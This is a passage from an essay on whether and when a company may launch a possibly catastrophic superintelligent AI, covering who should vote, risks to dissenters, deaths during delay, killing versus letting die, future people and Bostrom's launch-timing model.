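These objections are much weaker for a launch. Nobody has to work out who is affected, because a decision that might kill everyone affects everyone whichever way the vote goes. Foreigners also wouldn't need a vote on everything. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* suggests that distant people could vote only on the kinds of law that affect them, much as federations divide authority. The farmer could vote on the launch but not on American school budgets.

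But the principle determines only who should vote on matters that people ought to decide by voting. According to the same chapter, other principles determine which matters those are. So the all-affected principle supports Häggström's demand that the whole world be included, but it doesn't explain why a majority should be enough.

Children are affected as much as anyone, and leaving them out of the vote would bias the result, since they can wait longest for a safer system. In the 1980s the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. That would give children their share of the votes, but a sick parent would then cast her children's votes on a question where her interests conflict with theirs.

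In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö denies that anyone alive today can affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out of the decision doesn't violate the all-affected principle. One common argument for this view is that present choices change who is born later. A woman born in 2200 can't complain that an earlier generation should have chosen differently for her sake, because she would then never have existed. If a launch killed everyone, no such woman would exist. Someone who holds an impersonal view, on which possible future people also count, will find this argument beside the point, since the loss of all later generations may be the worst thing about extinction. A person with that view can still ask living voters to take the loss into account.

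### Risking the lives of people who voted no

If 60 percent of adults approved a launch with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, more than two billion adults would face that risk against their will. Democracies do sometimes impose deadly risks on people who object, most obviously through conscription. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, most of them as draftees. Roughly one in forty of those who served died, a higher risk than the 2 percent Aaronson would accept from AI.

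Conscription differs from a launch, however. A draft responds to an existing enemy, whereas a launch would create the danger. A draft puts some citizens at risk so that the rest survive, but a failed launch would leave nobody to protect. Many countries also excuse conscientious objectors, but nobody could opt out of the risk from a launch. Even so, the draft caused lasting resentment where it took people who had no vote. In most American states, men could be drafted at eighteen but could not vote until twenty-one, and this was a main argument for lowering the voting age in 1971.

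Vaccination mandates are a weaker precedent. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who refused a smallpox vaccine during an outbreak. The vaccine was much safer than the disease, and people who refused it could infect their neighbours. The court suggested that it might rule differently for someone whose health made the vaccine dangerous. A person who votes against launching an AI system poses no risk of infection to others, and she can't avoid the system's risks by paying a fine.

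A supermajority rule might protect the minority better. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, partly because a mistake would be hard to undo. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a launch, which people can't take back. After a vote to wait, they can vote again the next year, so repeated votes favour launching. If each annual vote had an independent 20 percent chance of approving the launch, the chance of approval within five years would be 67 percent.

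A high threshold for approval favours waiting. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule lets just over a third of voters block a launch that might lead to a cure for a dying patient. Its supporters have to argue that killing people by launching is worse than failing to save them by waiting. Many people hold this view, and it is reasonable, but it has to be justified to patients who could die during the delay.

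### The old, the sick and the young

A launch exposes the majority and the minority to the same chance of catastrophe, but the two groups don't have the same amount to lose. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and sick may die while they wait, and people with hard lives lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds.

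Suppose a launch has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe now and would have a 2 percent chance in ten years, and that anyone alive after a successful launch can expect to live for centuries. If the company launches now, the 82-year-old man with heart failure and his 20-year-old granddaughter each have a 90 percent chance of that long life. If it waits ten years, his chance falls to about 10 percent, because he will probably be dead by then, while hers rises to about 97 percent.

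On these figures, anyone whose chance of dying within ten years is below about 8 percent does better by waiting. People pass that point at around sixty in rich countries and somewhat earlier in poorer ones, so roughly three-quarters of the world's adults would gain from the delay. If all adults voted purely in their own interest, waiting would win easily. But most people would gain only a little, while the roughly 8 percent of people now alive who would die during those ten years would lose nearly everything. Because of those deaths, the share of humanity that reached the long life would be about 90 percent with or without the delay.

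The result also depends on how much the research would reduce the risk. If ten years of research would only reduce it from 10 to 9 percent, the dividing line would fall somewhere in people's thirties. Most adults would then do better with an immediate launch, and the young would be the minority in danger.

Bostrom worries in a footnote that a launch could be delayed forever. The people with influence over it may always prefer to wait if new people replace them before they become very old or very sick. A world electorate could behave the same way, since most of its members will always be fairly young. In the example, though, these voters gain from waiting only while the risk is still falling quickly, so self-interest would eventually lead them to stop waiting, although fear might prevent that.

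Many people think that policy should give extra weight to helping the worse off, a view called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best waiting time, because the worse off generally have the most to gain from an early launch. He considers the objection that people in poor countries are younger on average, so they could wait longer. This age difference narrows the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor countries, but doesn't close it.

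The conclusion depends partly on who counts as worse off. Old people seem worse off because they have few years left, which favours them, but they have also already had more of life. Bostrom rejects counting the years someone has already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, with only one dose of a treatment that would let its recipient live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years so far.

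The main exception is what Bostrom calls the *full cup* view, which holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond seventy adds little. The extra centuries of life that a successful launch could bring would then be worth much less, and the young would have the strongest claim to protection because a launch might kill them before they reach seventy. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

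He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. If a launch restored an 85-year-old woman to full health among her friends, it is hard to see why her next decade should matter less than her last. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but not that they want another thousand years. One can also reject the full cup view and still think that a child should have the chance to reach 70 before anyone else reaches 500.

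### Equal votes and unequal stakes

If the grandfather has much more to lose from a delay than his granddaughter has to gain, perhaps his vote should count for more. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a rule similar to Varelius's, weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if the votes count equally, but pass if the votes are weighted by stakes, so that each person gets what matters most to her. Angell and Huseby base the rule on autonomy, the idea that people should shape their own lives.

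The example is persuasive because everyone wins something. But a launch is a single decision with nothing to trade, and a young woman outvoted by dying men would not get her way on the next proposal. Angell and Huseby also say that because people have equal moral worth, no one may sacrifice the vital interests of some to benefit others, except in extreme cases. Both sides in a launch vote could appeal to that limit.

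The weights would also depend on disputed forecasts. If the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 2 percent, it changes the grandfather's chance of a long life by about 80 percentage points and his granddaughter's by about 7, so his vote would count about 11 times as much as hers. If it cuts the risk only to 9 percent, his vote would count about 180 times as much. Whoever chose the official estimate of safety progress could therefore decide the result. Counting votes equally leaves out how much people care, but it doesn't require agreement on the probability of catastrophe before the count.

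Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed giving everyone the same total amount of voting power, to divide among all the decisions that affect them. The grandfather could then use all of his on the launch. His granddaughter could do the same, and probably would because her life is also at stake, so the result would be close to one person, one vote. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would instead adjust votes according to how badly off people are. That might help the sick and the poor, but officials would have to rank eight billion people by misfortune. For a decision that puts every voter's life at risk, equal votes seem better, combined with firm promises to the people the result leaves worst off. If the majority voted to wait, for example, it could pay for a large programme of ordinary medical research.

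### Whether the public knows enough

In 2011, members of LessWrong argued about whether the public should have any part in the decision. One participant, who wanted to see self-improving AGI, thought the public would never consent to it, however honestly its supporters made their case. In the participant's view, understanding the case required giving up too many ordinary intuitions, and religion had a head start of thousands of years. The participant saw only two options, which were for developers to promise not to launch without the approval of an absolute majority of the planet's citizens, or to accept that people below a certain standard of rationality should not shape the future, and preferred the second.

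Another participant thought people would come to believe almost anything if someone kept explaining how they would benefit, and added that there could be more than one vote. This participant suggested that each community send a few of its cleverest members as representatives to argue for its interests, so that supporters would need to persuade far fewer people. The first participant replied that choosing the cleverest would be elitist, while elections would produce ordinary politicians who were good at flattery. The participant who had suggested representatives conceded that the system might not be better overall, but said a small group of politicians would be easier to educate or bribe.

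Neither of them gave the public's answer any authority. One wanted to ignore a refusal, and the other wanted to keep pressing people until they said yes. Permission from bribed representatives would have as little authority as a verdict from a bribed judge. Elected representatives can speak for voters, even if they aren't the most rational people available, because voters chose them and can remove them.

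The worry about voters' competence still deserves an answer. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He considers giving more political power to people who know more, a system called *epistocracy*. This system seems well suited to deciding whether to launch a powerful AI, since few voters could say how engineers test one for hidden aims.

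Brennan's standard of competence applies to anyone who makes the decision, including the company's directors. Even if the public is too ignorant to decide, the directors may not be competent either. Experts disagree so widely about the probability of catastrophe that some of them must be badly wrong, and nobody has shown which. The company also has a financial interest in the answer.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a society ought to do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*. In his view, political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Any group selected for its education may also share biases that nobody has yet noticed. AI engineers are one such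 group, since many are young, well paid and proud of what they are building.

Much of what a voter has to decide isn't technical. Engineers may know more about whether the risk is 2 percent or 20, but a voter knows better than they do whether she would accept a 2 percent risk for a chance of living to 500. It would be sensible for experts whom the company doesn't pay to estimate the risk, and for voters to decide whether to take it.

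Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough either, since tossing a coin is fair. He wants a procedure that also tends to produce good decisions. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how voting can do this on factual questions. If 10,001 people each have an independent 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 49 percent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. People voting on a launch would not judge independently, because most would hear the same few experts and see the same advertisements. So Häggström had good reason in his 2025 paper to ask for a well-informed electorate as well as an election.

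### An unauthorised launch that turns out well

Suppose the world votes, 62 percent choose to wait ten years, and the directors launch the system on 1 June anyway. The system turns out to be aligned. Within two years it has produced cures for cancer and heart disease, the 82-year-old man is hiking, and nine in ten people tell pollsters they are glad the directors launched it.

This approval isn't permission. The directors could have counted on it in advance, because if the launch had failed, nobody would have been left to disapprove. As with GPT-5, the good outcome also doesn't show that the risk was reasonable.

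Suppose instead that the directors had taken no such risk, because they had a sound proof that the system was safe, but nobody outside the company could check it. Their decision would then have been correct on the evidence as well as in its result. The complaint about legitimacy would remain, because most people had refused and the directors had no right to overrule them. Outsiders can't tell a company with a sound proof from one with a mistaken proof, so a rule that lets confident developers ignore a vote would protect nobody. The directors would also hold enormous power that no one had given them. They could make partial amends by handing control of the system to a body that people had chosen.

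A vote can also have terrible results. If 62 percent had voted to launch, the decision would have been legitimate even if the system had then killed everyone. If the directors had respected the vote to wait, about 62 million people would have died in the first year alone, many of whom the system could have saved.

Other concerns can outweigh legitimacy. If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth next week and only the new system could deflect it, few people would insist on counting the votes before launching it. Ordinary deaths make the directors' decision harder to defend than an asteroid would, because the people who voted to wait already knew about those deaths.

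## Deaths during delay: the argument and its premises

People who vote to wait know that others will die in the meantime. Supporters of a fast launch use those deaths as an argument against stopping to ask for consent at all. The argument has four premises:

1. About 170,000 people die each day.
2. A successful launch would prevent many such deaths.
3. Seeking the public's consent postpones the launch.
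4. Deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented count against the delay.

It follows that seeking consent means losing lives that an earlier launch would save. To conclude that the company may launch without asking, one must also assume that saving those lives matters more than getting consent. The objector in the 2010 thread took this for granted.

The first premise is the easiest to check. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which uses United Nations estimates, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023, since updated) gives 63 million for 2025, and they expect the number to keep rising as the world's population ages. The UN projects about 123 million deaths in 2100, so a year of delay late in the century would coincide with far more deaths than a year of delay now.

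The third premise is true only if the company would otherwise launch sooner. If it held its vote during the brief pause that Bostrom often recommends before full deployment, the vote itself would cause no additional deaths. But people could vote for a much longer wait, and respecting that result might lead to many deaths.

### How the argument developed

Bostrom (2003) set out an early version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper about what is lost by settling space late. He estimated that the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10<sup>23</sup> people, so every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Despite that figure, he put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving a decade late would lose a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction would lose all of them. He estimated that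 cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. In 2003, it would have cut some six billion lives short by about 40 years each. Bostrom thought this comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, and so very important but not overriding. He added that some people alive at the time might survive long enough to benefit from vastly better technology, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. Those people would lose an enormous amount by dying slightly too soon. Someone who takes the person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age. The second danger is a reason to hurry that hardly matters on an impersonal view, which counts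 possible future people.

The argument reached a wider audience in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the largest AI systems. One critic replied on Twitter that people with terminal illnesses could not wait until Christmas. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who wanted AI development to go much more slowly, thought this deserved a serious answer. She pointed out that the world has tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers and that advanced AI might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. With that many, a cure for cancer otherwise expected by 2200 might come within years. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she accepted that faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still favoured going slowly, because nobody could undo a catastrophe. One man who had thought about the question while his wife was dying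 responded that he agreed with her.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, draws the opposite conclusion. In one forum post he compared a 1 percent chance of dying because of AI with an 8.3 percent chance of dying of old age, roughly the share of people alive today who will die within a decade. He granted that the second risk falls mostly on the elderly, while the first falls on everyone. He also claimed that more people would die during a two-year pause than the pause would save, even if it halved the risk from AI. That depends on how large the risk is. About 1.5 percent of the world's population dies in two years. Halving a 1 percent risk would save fewer people than that, but halving a 10 percent risk would save over three times as many. Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

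Bostrom's 2026 paper returns to the person-affecting half of his 2003 argument, with superintelligence as the life-saving technology. He writes that people's life expectancy is clearly higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version he posted on LessWrong, he calls this only plausible. The weaker wording is easier to defend because the claim depends on several quantities that nobody has measured.

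### From the gross toll to a net one

The *gross* toll of a year's delay is the 62 million people who die in a year. The *net* toll, the number who die because of the delay, can be estimated by multiplying the gross toll by the chance that the launch succeeds, the share of those people whom the new medicine could save, and the share of that group whom it would reach in time.

Suppose the launch has a 90 percent chance of success. Suppose also that the system's medicine could prevent 80 percent of deaths. This is optimistic but not absurd for a superintelligence, since injuries account for only about 8 percent of deaths and disease for nearly all the rest. Finally, suppose it reaches half of the people it could save. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that more than half the world's population lacked full access to essential health services in 2021, so even this would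 require faster progress than medicine usually makes. The net toll of a year's delay is then

62 million × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 22 million,

or about 61,000 people a day. With a 50 percent chance of success, medicine that could prevent half of deaths and treatment for a quarter of those patients, it falls to 3.9 million. That is a sixteenth of the gross toll, but still more than three times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year.

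The share of preventable deaths is easy to overestimate, because a person saved from one disease soon becomes vulnerable to another. Demographers have calculated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in the United States. An 82-year-old with a healthy new heart may still develop dementia at 84. A launch would postpone most deaths for long only if it led to treatments for ageing itself, which is why Bostrom relies on rejuvenation rather than separate cures.

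The number of deaths caused by a delay depends partly on how quickly new treatments reach people. Suppose that they reach nobody in the first year after a launch, 10 percent of the people they could save in the second year, 20 percent in the third, and so on until they level off at 50 percent in the sixth. A one-year delay moves this schedule back by a year. It causes no extra deaths in the first year, because nobody would have received the treatments then. In each of the next five years, the share of people saved is 10 percentage points lower than it would have been, which comes to about 4.5 million extra deaths a year and 22 million in total.

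So if treatments arrive slowly, the delay causes about as many deaths as it would if they arrived quickly, but the deaths come later. This weakens arguments that appeal to the people who are dying now. Most of the 170,000 people who die on the day of a world vote would have died even if the company had launched that morning. The delay mainly harms people who will fall ill some years later, just before the treatments would have reached them without the delay. Many of them are healthy on the day of the vote and don't know that its result will determine whether they live.

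The deaths during a delay have to be weighed against any lives the delay saves. If the company uses the extra year for safety research that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, the delay saves about 25 million of the world's 8.2 billion people in expectation, slightly more than the 22 million who die in the example. If the research achieves nothing, no saved lives offset those deaths. How long the company should keep waiting as safety progress slows is a separate calculation.

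### How quickly medicine could follow a launch

AI has already helped to design drugs, and in one of the best-documented cases the steps after design took longer than the design itself. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule, rentosertib, to act on that target. It had a candidate by early 2021, after about a year and a half of work. In June 2025, more than four years later, *Nature Medicine* published results from a trial with 71 patients. Over twelve weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20.

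This is encouraging, because the disease normally only gets worse. But the trial mainly tested safety, and it was far too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. Human testing had already taken longer than designing the molecule, and larger trials were still to come. According to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from first human trials to approval in the United States between 2011 and 2020, and about 8 percent of those that entered trials succeeded. Better design could raise the success rate considerably, but it would do less to shorten a trial of whether a drug makes healthy 60-year-olds less likely to die by 70.

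Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster medicine can move in an emergency. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and regulators authorised it that December. Distribution was still slow. By the end of 2021 more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, though fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. HIV treatment spread even more slowly. Effective drug combinations became standard in rich countries in 1996, but deaths from AIDS worldwide kept rising until about 2004, largely because most patients lived in countries that could not afford the drugs.

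Bostrom thinks AI systems that fall just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then be distributed around the world. This supports his case against long pauses, because people would keep dying at much the same rate during one. But his basic model assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence immediately cuts mortality to roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old. Trials and distribution would presumably delay a superintelligence's treatments for a while too.

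An advocate of speed can answer that a superintelligence would find ways around these obstacles. It might predict a drug's effects well enough to replace most human trials, run factories far more efficiently, or design robots to build new ones. Dying patients might also take untested drugs where the law allowed it. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI could manage its own spread through the economy, but calls regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer gap. Regulators answer to governments, which answer in part to the public. If a company launches without asking the public and then needs people to trust its drugs, it may lose some of the time it hoped to save.

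Lack of money could be a harder obstacle to saving lives than lack of scientific knowledge. Nearly five million children die each year before their fifth birthday, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat. These children die because they are poor, their health systems are weak and other people have other priorities. A superintelligence might make medicine so cheap that these obstacles no longer matter, but its owners would still have to decide to supply the medicine. A company that cites those children as a reason to launch sooner could commit before the launch to treating them for free.

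### Whether a rushed launch would save the sick

The argument assumes that a launch now would probably save the people who are dying. Yudkowsky denies this in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page he wrote with Soares to accompany their book. He once tried to bring about advanced AI as quickly as possible, and he still thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never built it. He accepts that delay would lead to more deaths if a launch went well, but he expects that a rushed superintelligence "kills exactly the same people" as the diseases would have, along with everyone else.

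If he is right about the risk, this reply is decisive. With a 1 percent chance of success instead of 90, the net toll in the earlier example falls from 22 million to about 250,000 a year, while a launch would almost certainly kill eight billion people. But the reply depends on his estimate of the risk. At a 50 percent chance of success, the net toll is still about 12 million a year. Yudkowsky and Barnett could accept the same four premises and disagree only about the probability of catastrophe.

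Yudkowsky also argues that the sick have hopes other than superintelligence. Researchers can go on developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines, with help from AI systems built for narrow medical tasks. Every death this prevents lowers the net toll of delay, which includes only people whom a launch would save and ordinary medicine would not. Global life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73 today without superintelligence. Much of that gain, however, came from keeping children and young adults alive, and medicine has done much less to slow ageing. Narrow systems also carry some danger, since a model that is good at designing antiviral treatments may also be good at designing viruses.

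In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far. One commenter objected that he had modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely it was that ageing could be treated without superintelligence. The objection is fair because he accepts that such a treatment could considerably delay the best launch date. But it doesn't show that a treatment is coming, and a company that waited for one might wait a very long time.

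Yudkowsky's other suggestion is brain preservation. If a person's brain can be preserved well enough after death, a later and safer superintelligence might be able to revive her, so dying during the delay would not have to mean missing the cure. He considers this a better bet for the dying than a rogue superintelligence. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve enough, but he notes that almost nobody signs up and that the social obstacles look formidable. No one has been revived, and the procedure costs more than most people could pay. Governments that delay a launch could offer it free to anyone dying in the meantime, which would at least give people who were outvoted some chance of receiving the cure.

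He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a chance of a cure. Advocates of speed often speak for these people. Some patients would surely say yes, but others would feel the way the man with the dying wife did.

### Killing people and letting them die

Suppose the chance of success is 90 percent, so that the net toll of delay is large. The fourth premise is that these deaths count against the delay, and it is hard to deny that they count for something. But advocates of speed often need them to count as much as deaths the launch might cause, and many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. The company would be killing a man if it launched a system that killed him, but letting him die if it waited and he died of heart disease.

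The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. He may drive past one other person in danger and let that person die, because he can't save everyone. But he may not run over a man trapped on the only road to the five. A launch differs somewhat from running the man over, because it will probably kill nobody. People do accept small risks from rescuers, such as the danger of a speeding ambulance, but an ambulance driver may not take a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in the city.

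Barnett thinks the distinction favours the other side. If he got cancer, he would consider himself harmed by anyone who had prevented the development of a cure. He compares a government that forbids companies to advance AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another commenter answered that the disease is what kills the patient, and that nobody could sue a scientist for retiring a year before discovering the cure. Barnett replied that choosing not to advance medicine is different from stopping others by force.

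He is right about that, and it matters who causes the delay. A company that holds back its own system while people vote resembles the scientist who retires early, although its duty to help is stronger if the cure is already in its data centre. A government that bans the launch actively prevents a rescue. But preventing a rescue is wrong mainly when the rescue would endanger nobody else. If the surgeon planned to take a kidney from an unwilling stranger, the police would be right to stop him, and they would not be murdering the patient who needed it.

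Kidney donation also illustrates a limit on what people may demand of others, even to save lives. Thousands of people die each year waiting for a transplant. Most healthy adults could give up a kidney, and the operation kills only about one donor in 10,000, yet no democracy forces anyone to donate. The 82-year-old man with heart failure has a strong claim to his granddaughter's care, and perhaps to her taxes, but hardly anyone would say that he may make her take a one-in-10,000 risk of death to save him. A launch with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would expose her to a risk a thousand times as large.

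An advocate of speed can fairly object that the unwilling donor gets nothing, while the granddaughter might gain centuries of healthy life from the launch. That makes the risk more like an operation she might choose for herself. But it doesn't entitle her grandfather or the company to choose it for her, and if she would gain so much, they have a good chance of persuading her.

The distinction between killing and letting die may also be outweighed when enough lives are at stake. Many people who would never push one man off a bridge to save five might do it to save a million. A net toll of 22 million deaths a year could well be large enough. But a 10 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 820 million expected deaths, so large numbers don't automatically favour the launch. The case for delay depends on how much of that risk the company could remove by waiting. If waiting would remove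 almost none of it, the distinction gives the company much less reason to delay, since a later launch would impose nearly the same danger on nearly the same people. They would still be entitled to ask why the company may launch at all.

### People who do not exist yet

These calculations all leave out people who have not been born. A critic of Bostrom's paper illustrated this by comparing two launches. The first has some chance, say 10 percent, of killing everyone, and otherwise gives everyone a very long life. The second is certain to kill 10 percent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest very long lives. Each person has the same prospects in both cases, so the launches are equally good if only expected lifespans count. But the second leaves more than seven billion survivors, who can have children and carry on everything that people value. The critic thought the second launch plainly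 horrible, and inferred that the first must be worse for anyone who cares about the future at all.

Bostrom answered that his models leave out much that matters, and that killing a random part of the population may be worse than letting technology progress, even if the consequences are the same. That is a reasonable reply, but it implies that how people die can matter as well as how many die. Someone who accepts this can't simply compare the number of deaths from a delay with the number from a failed launch.

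On the impersonal view, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs the 22 million deaths that a year's delay might cause. Haggstrom complains that his own concern for future generations falls outside Bostrom's analysis, and he doubts that most people care only about their own well-being.

Barnett has two replies. The first is that if each of 10<sup>23</sup> possible people counts as much as a living person, everyone alive today hardly matters by comparison, and he rejects any moral view with that result. This is a serious objection to giving possible people full weight, but it is much weaker against someone who gives them a little weight, or who thinks that the end of humanity would be a great loss beyond the deaths of the individuals involved. People can hold that last view without believing that billions of patients should die so that the population is larger in the year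 one million.

Barnett's second reply is that an AI system that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization of its own, whereas an asteroid that destroyed all life on Earth would leave nobody to build one. If the members of that civilization were conscious and flourishing, an impartial utilitarian should count their lives too. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but points out that this is a concern for existing people, who also have much to gain from a faster launch.

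He is right that the argument in *Astronomical Waste* doesn't automatically apply to AI, because it concerns the loss of all valuable life, not human life in particular. But he hasn't shown that the AI system's successors would be conscious or want anything worth having. He treats their civilization as equally likely to be better or worse than a human one. Critics reply that a system that had just killed eight billion people would be unlikely to share the concerns that make human life good. People who want their grandchildren to inherit the world also don't seem to need to apologise for it, just as a parent can save her own child before a stranger's without being mistaken about the value of strangers.

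That wish suggests a reason to care about the future that doesn't depend on the impersonal view. People now alive want their children to have children, and want their languages, religions and unfinished work to outlast them. A calculation in years of life leaves these wishes out, even though they belong to existing people. When critics raised this point, Bostrom replied that voters and governments do little for people born centuries from now and often leave them large debts. The critics responded that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and try to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Both are right about what governments do, but people can neglect a distant generation and still care whether it exists.

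Concern for future people supports a slower launch but gives little reason to ask the public's permission. A director who cared only about the far future would wait as long as waiting made humanity safer, even if most people alive wanted the cures at once. If she decided that another danger was about to destroy humanity and only a superintelligence could prevent it, she would launch immediately, even if everyone alive objected.

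## How long a wait would be worth it: Bostrom's timing model

A later launch gives researchers more time to make the system safe, but people die during the wait. Bostrom's 2026 paper combines both effects in a formula for how many years a company should wait. The formula needs only four numbers, so anyone with a calculator can change one and see how the answer changes. It measures outcomes in expected years of life for people who are alive now, and has no term for whether anybody agreed to the launch.

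### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a decision-maker who must launch today or give up the system for good. He takes the average person to have 40 years left without it, since people worldwide live to about 73 and half of them are already over 30 or so. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year, and someone who kept that risk for life would live for another 1,400 years on average. A launch then raises life expectancy if

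(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the catastrophe probability. This holds for every x below about 97 percent. At 97 percent, each person has a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more years, which averages out at 42 years and so narrowly beats 40. She also has a 97 percent chance of dying because of the launch.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom said it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable on the strength of this model, which shows only that life expectancy goes up. He also said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. The highest risk worth taking depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average life, that risk would fall to 33 percent.

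A launch that helps people on average can also leave some of them worse off. Suppose the medicine reaches only half of the world's people. People would still gain on average from a launch with a risk of up to 94 percent. But the half who never receive the medicine would have 40 years left after a successful launch, the same as without one, so any risk would be a pure loss for them and they would have no selfish reason to consent to it.

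### When to stop waiting

A company that can choose its launch date has a harder problem, because the risk may fall while it waits. Bostrom describes the problem with these quantities:

- m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, which gives people 40 more years on average.
- m<sub>1</sub> is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
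- p<sub>0</sub> is the catastrophe probability if the company launches today.
- g is safety progress, the share of the remaining risk that each year of research removes. If g is 10 percent, a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two.
- r = −ln(1 − g) expresses the same progress as a continuous rate. For a g of 10 percent, r is about 0.105.

If the company launches after t years, the average person can expect to live for

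E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub>

more years. The part before the plus sign is the time people live, on average, while they wait. The rest multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow a success. E(t) is highest when the company waits for

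t* = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the company should launch immediately.

The formula is equivalent to a threshold rule, under which the company should launch once the catastrophe probability has fallen to (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r). This is 18.6 percent when safety progress is 10 percent a year. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by nearly 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch. That loss is also about 2 percentage points, so further waiting no longer helps.

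Bostrom calculated the best wait for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly safety progress | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

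In Bostrom's model, long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, the company soon has a safe enough system. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so launching immediately is the best choice in the model even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom labels a rate of 10 percent a year moderate, but nobody has measured how fast safety research actually progresses.

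A reader who rebuilt the model found a mistake in this table in version 1.0 of the paper. For a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. This looks like a copying error, because 14.3 is also the figure beside it, for an 80 percent risk. The mistake doesn't affect the other results.

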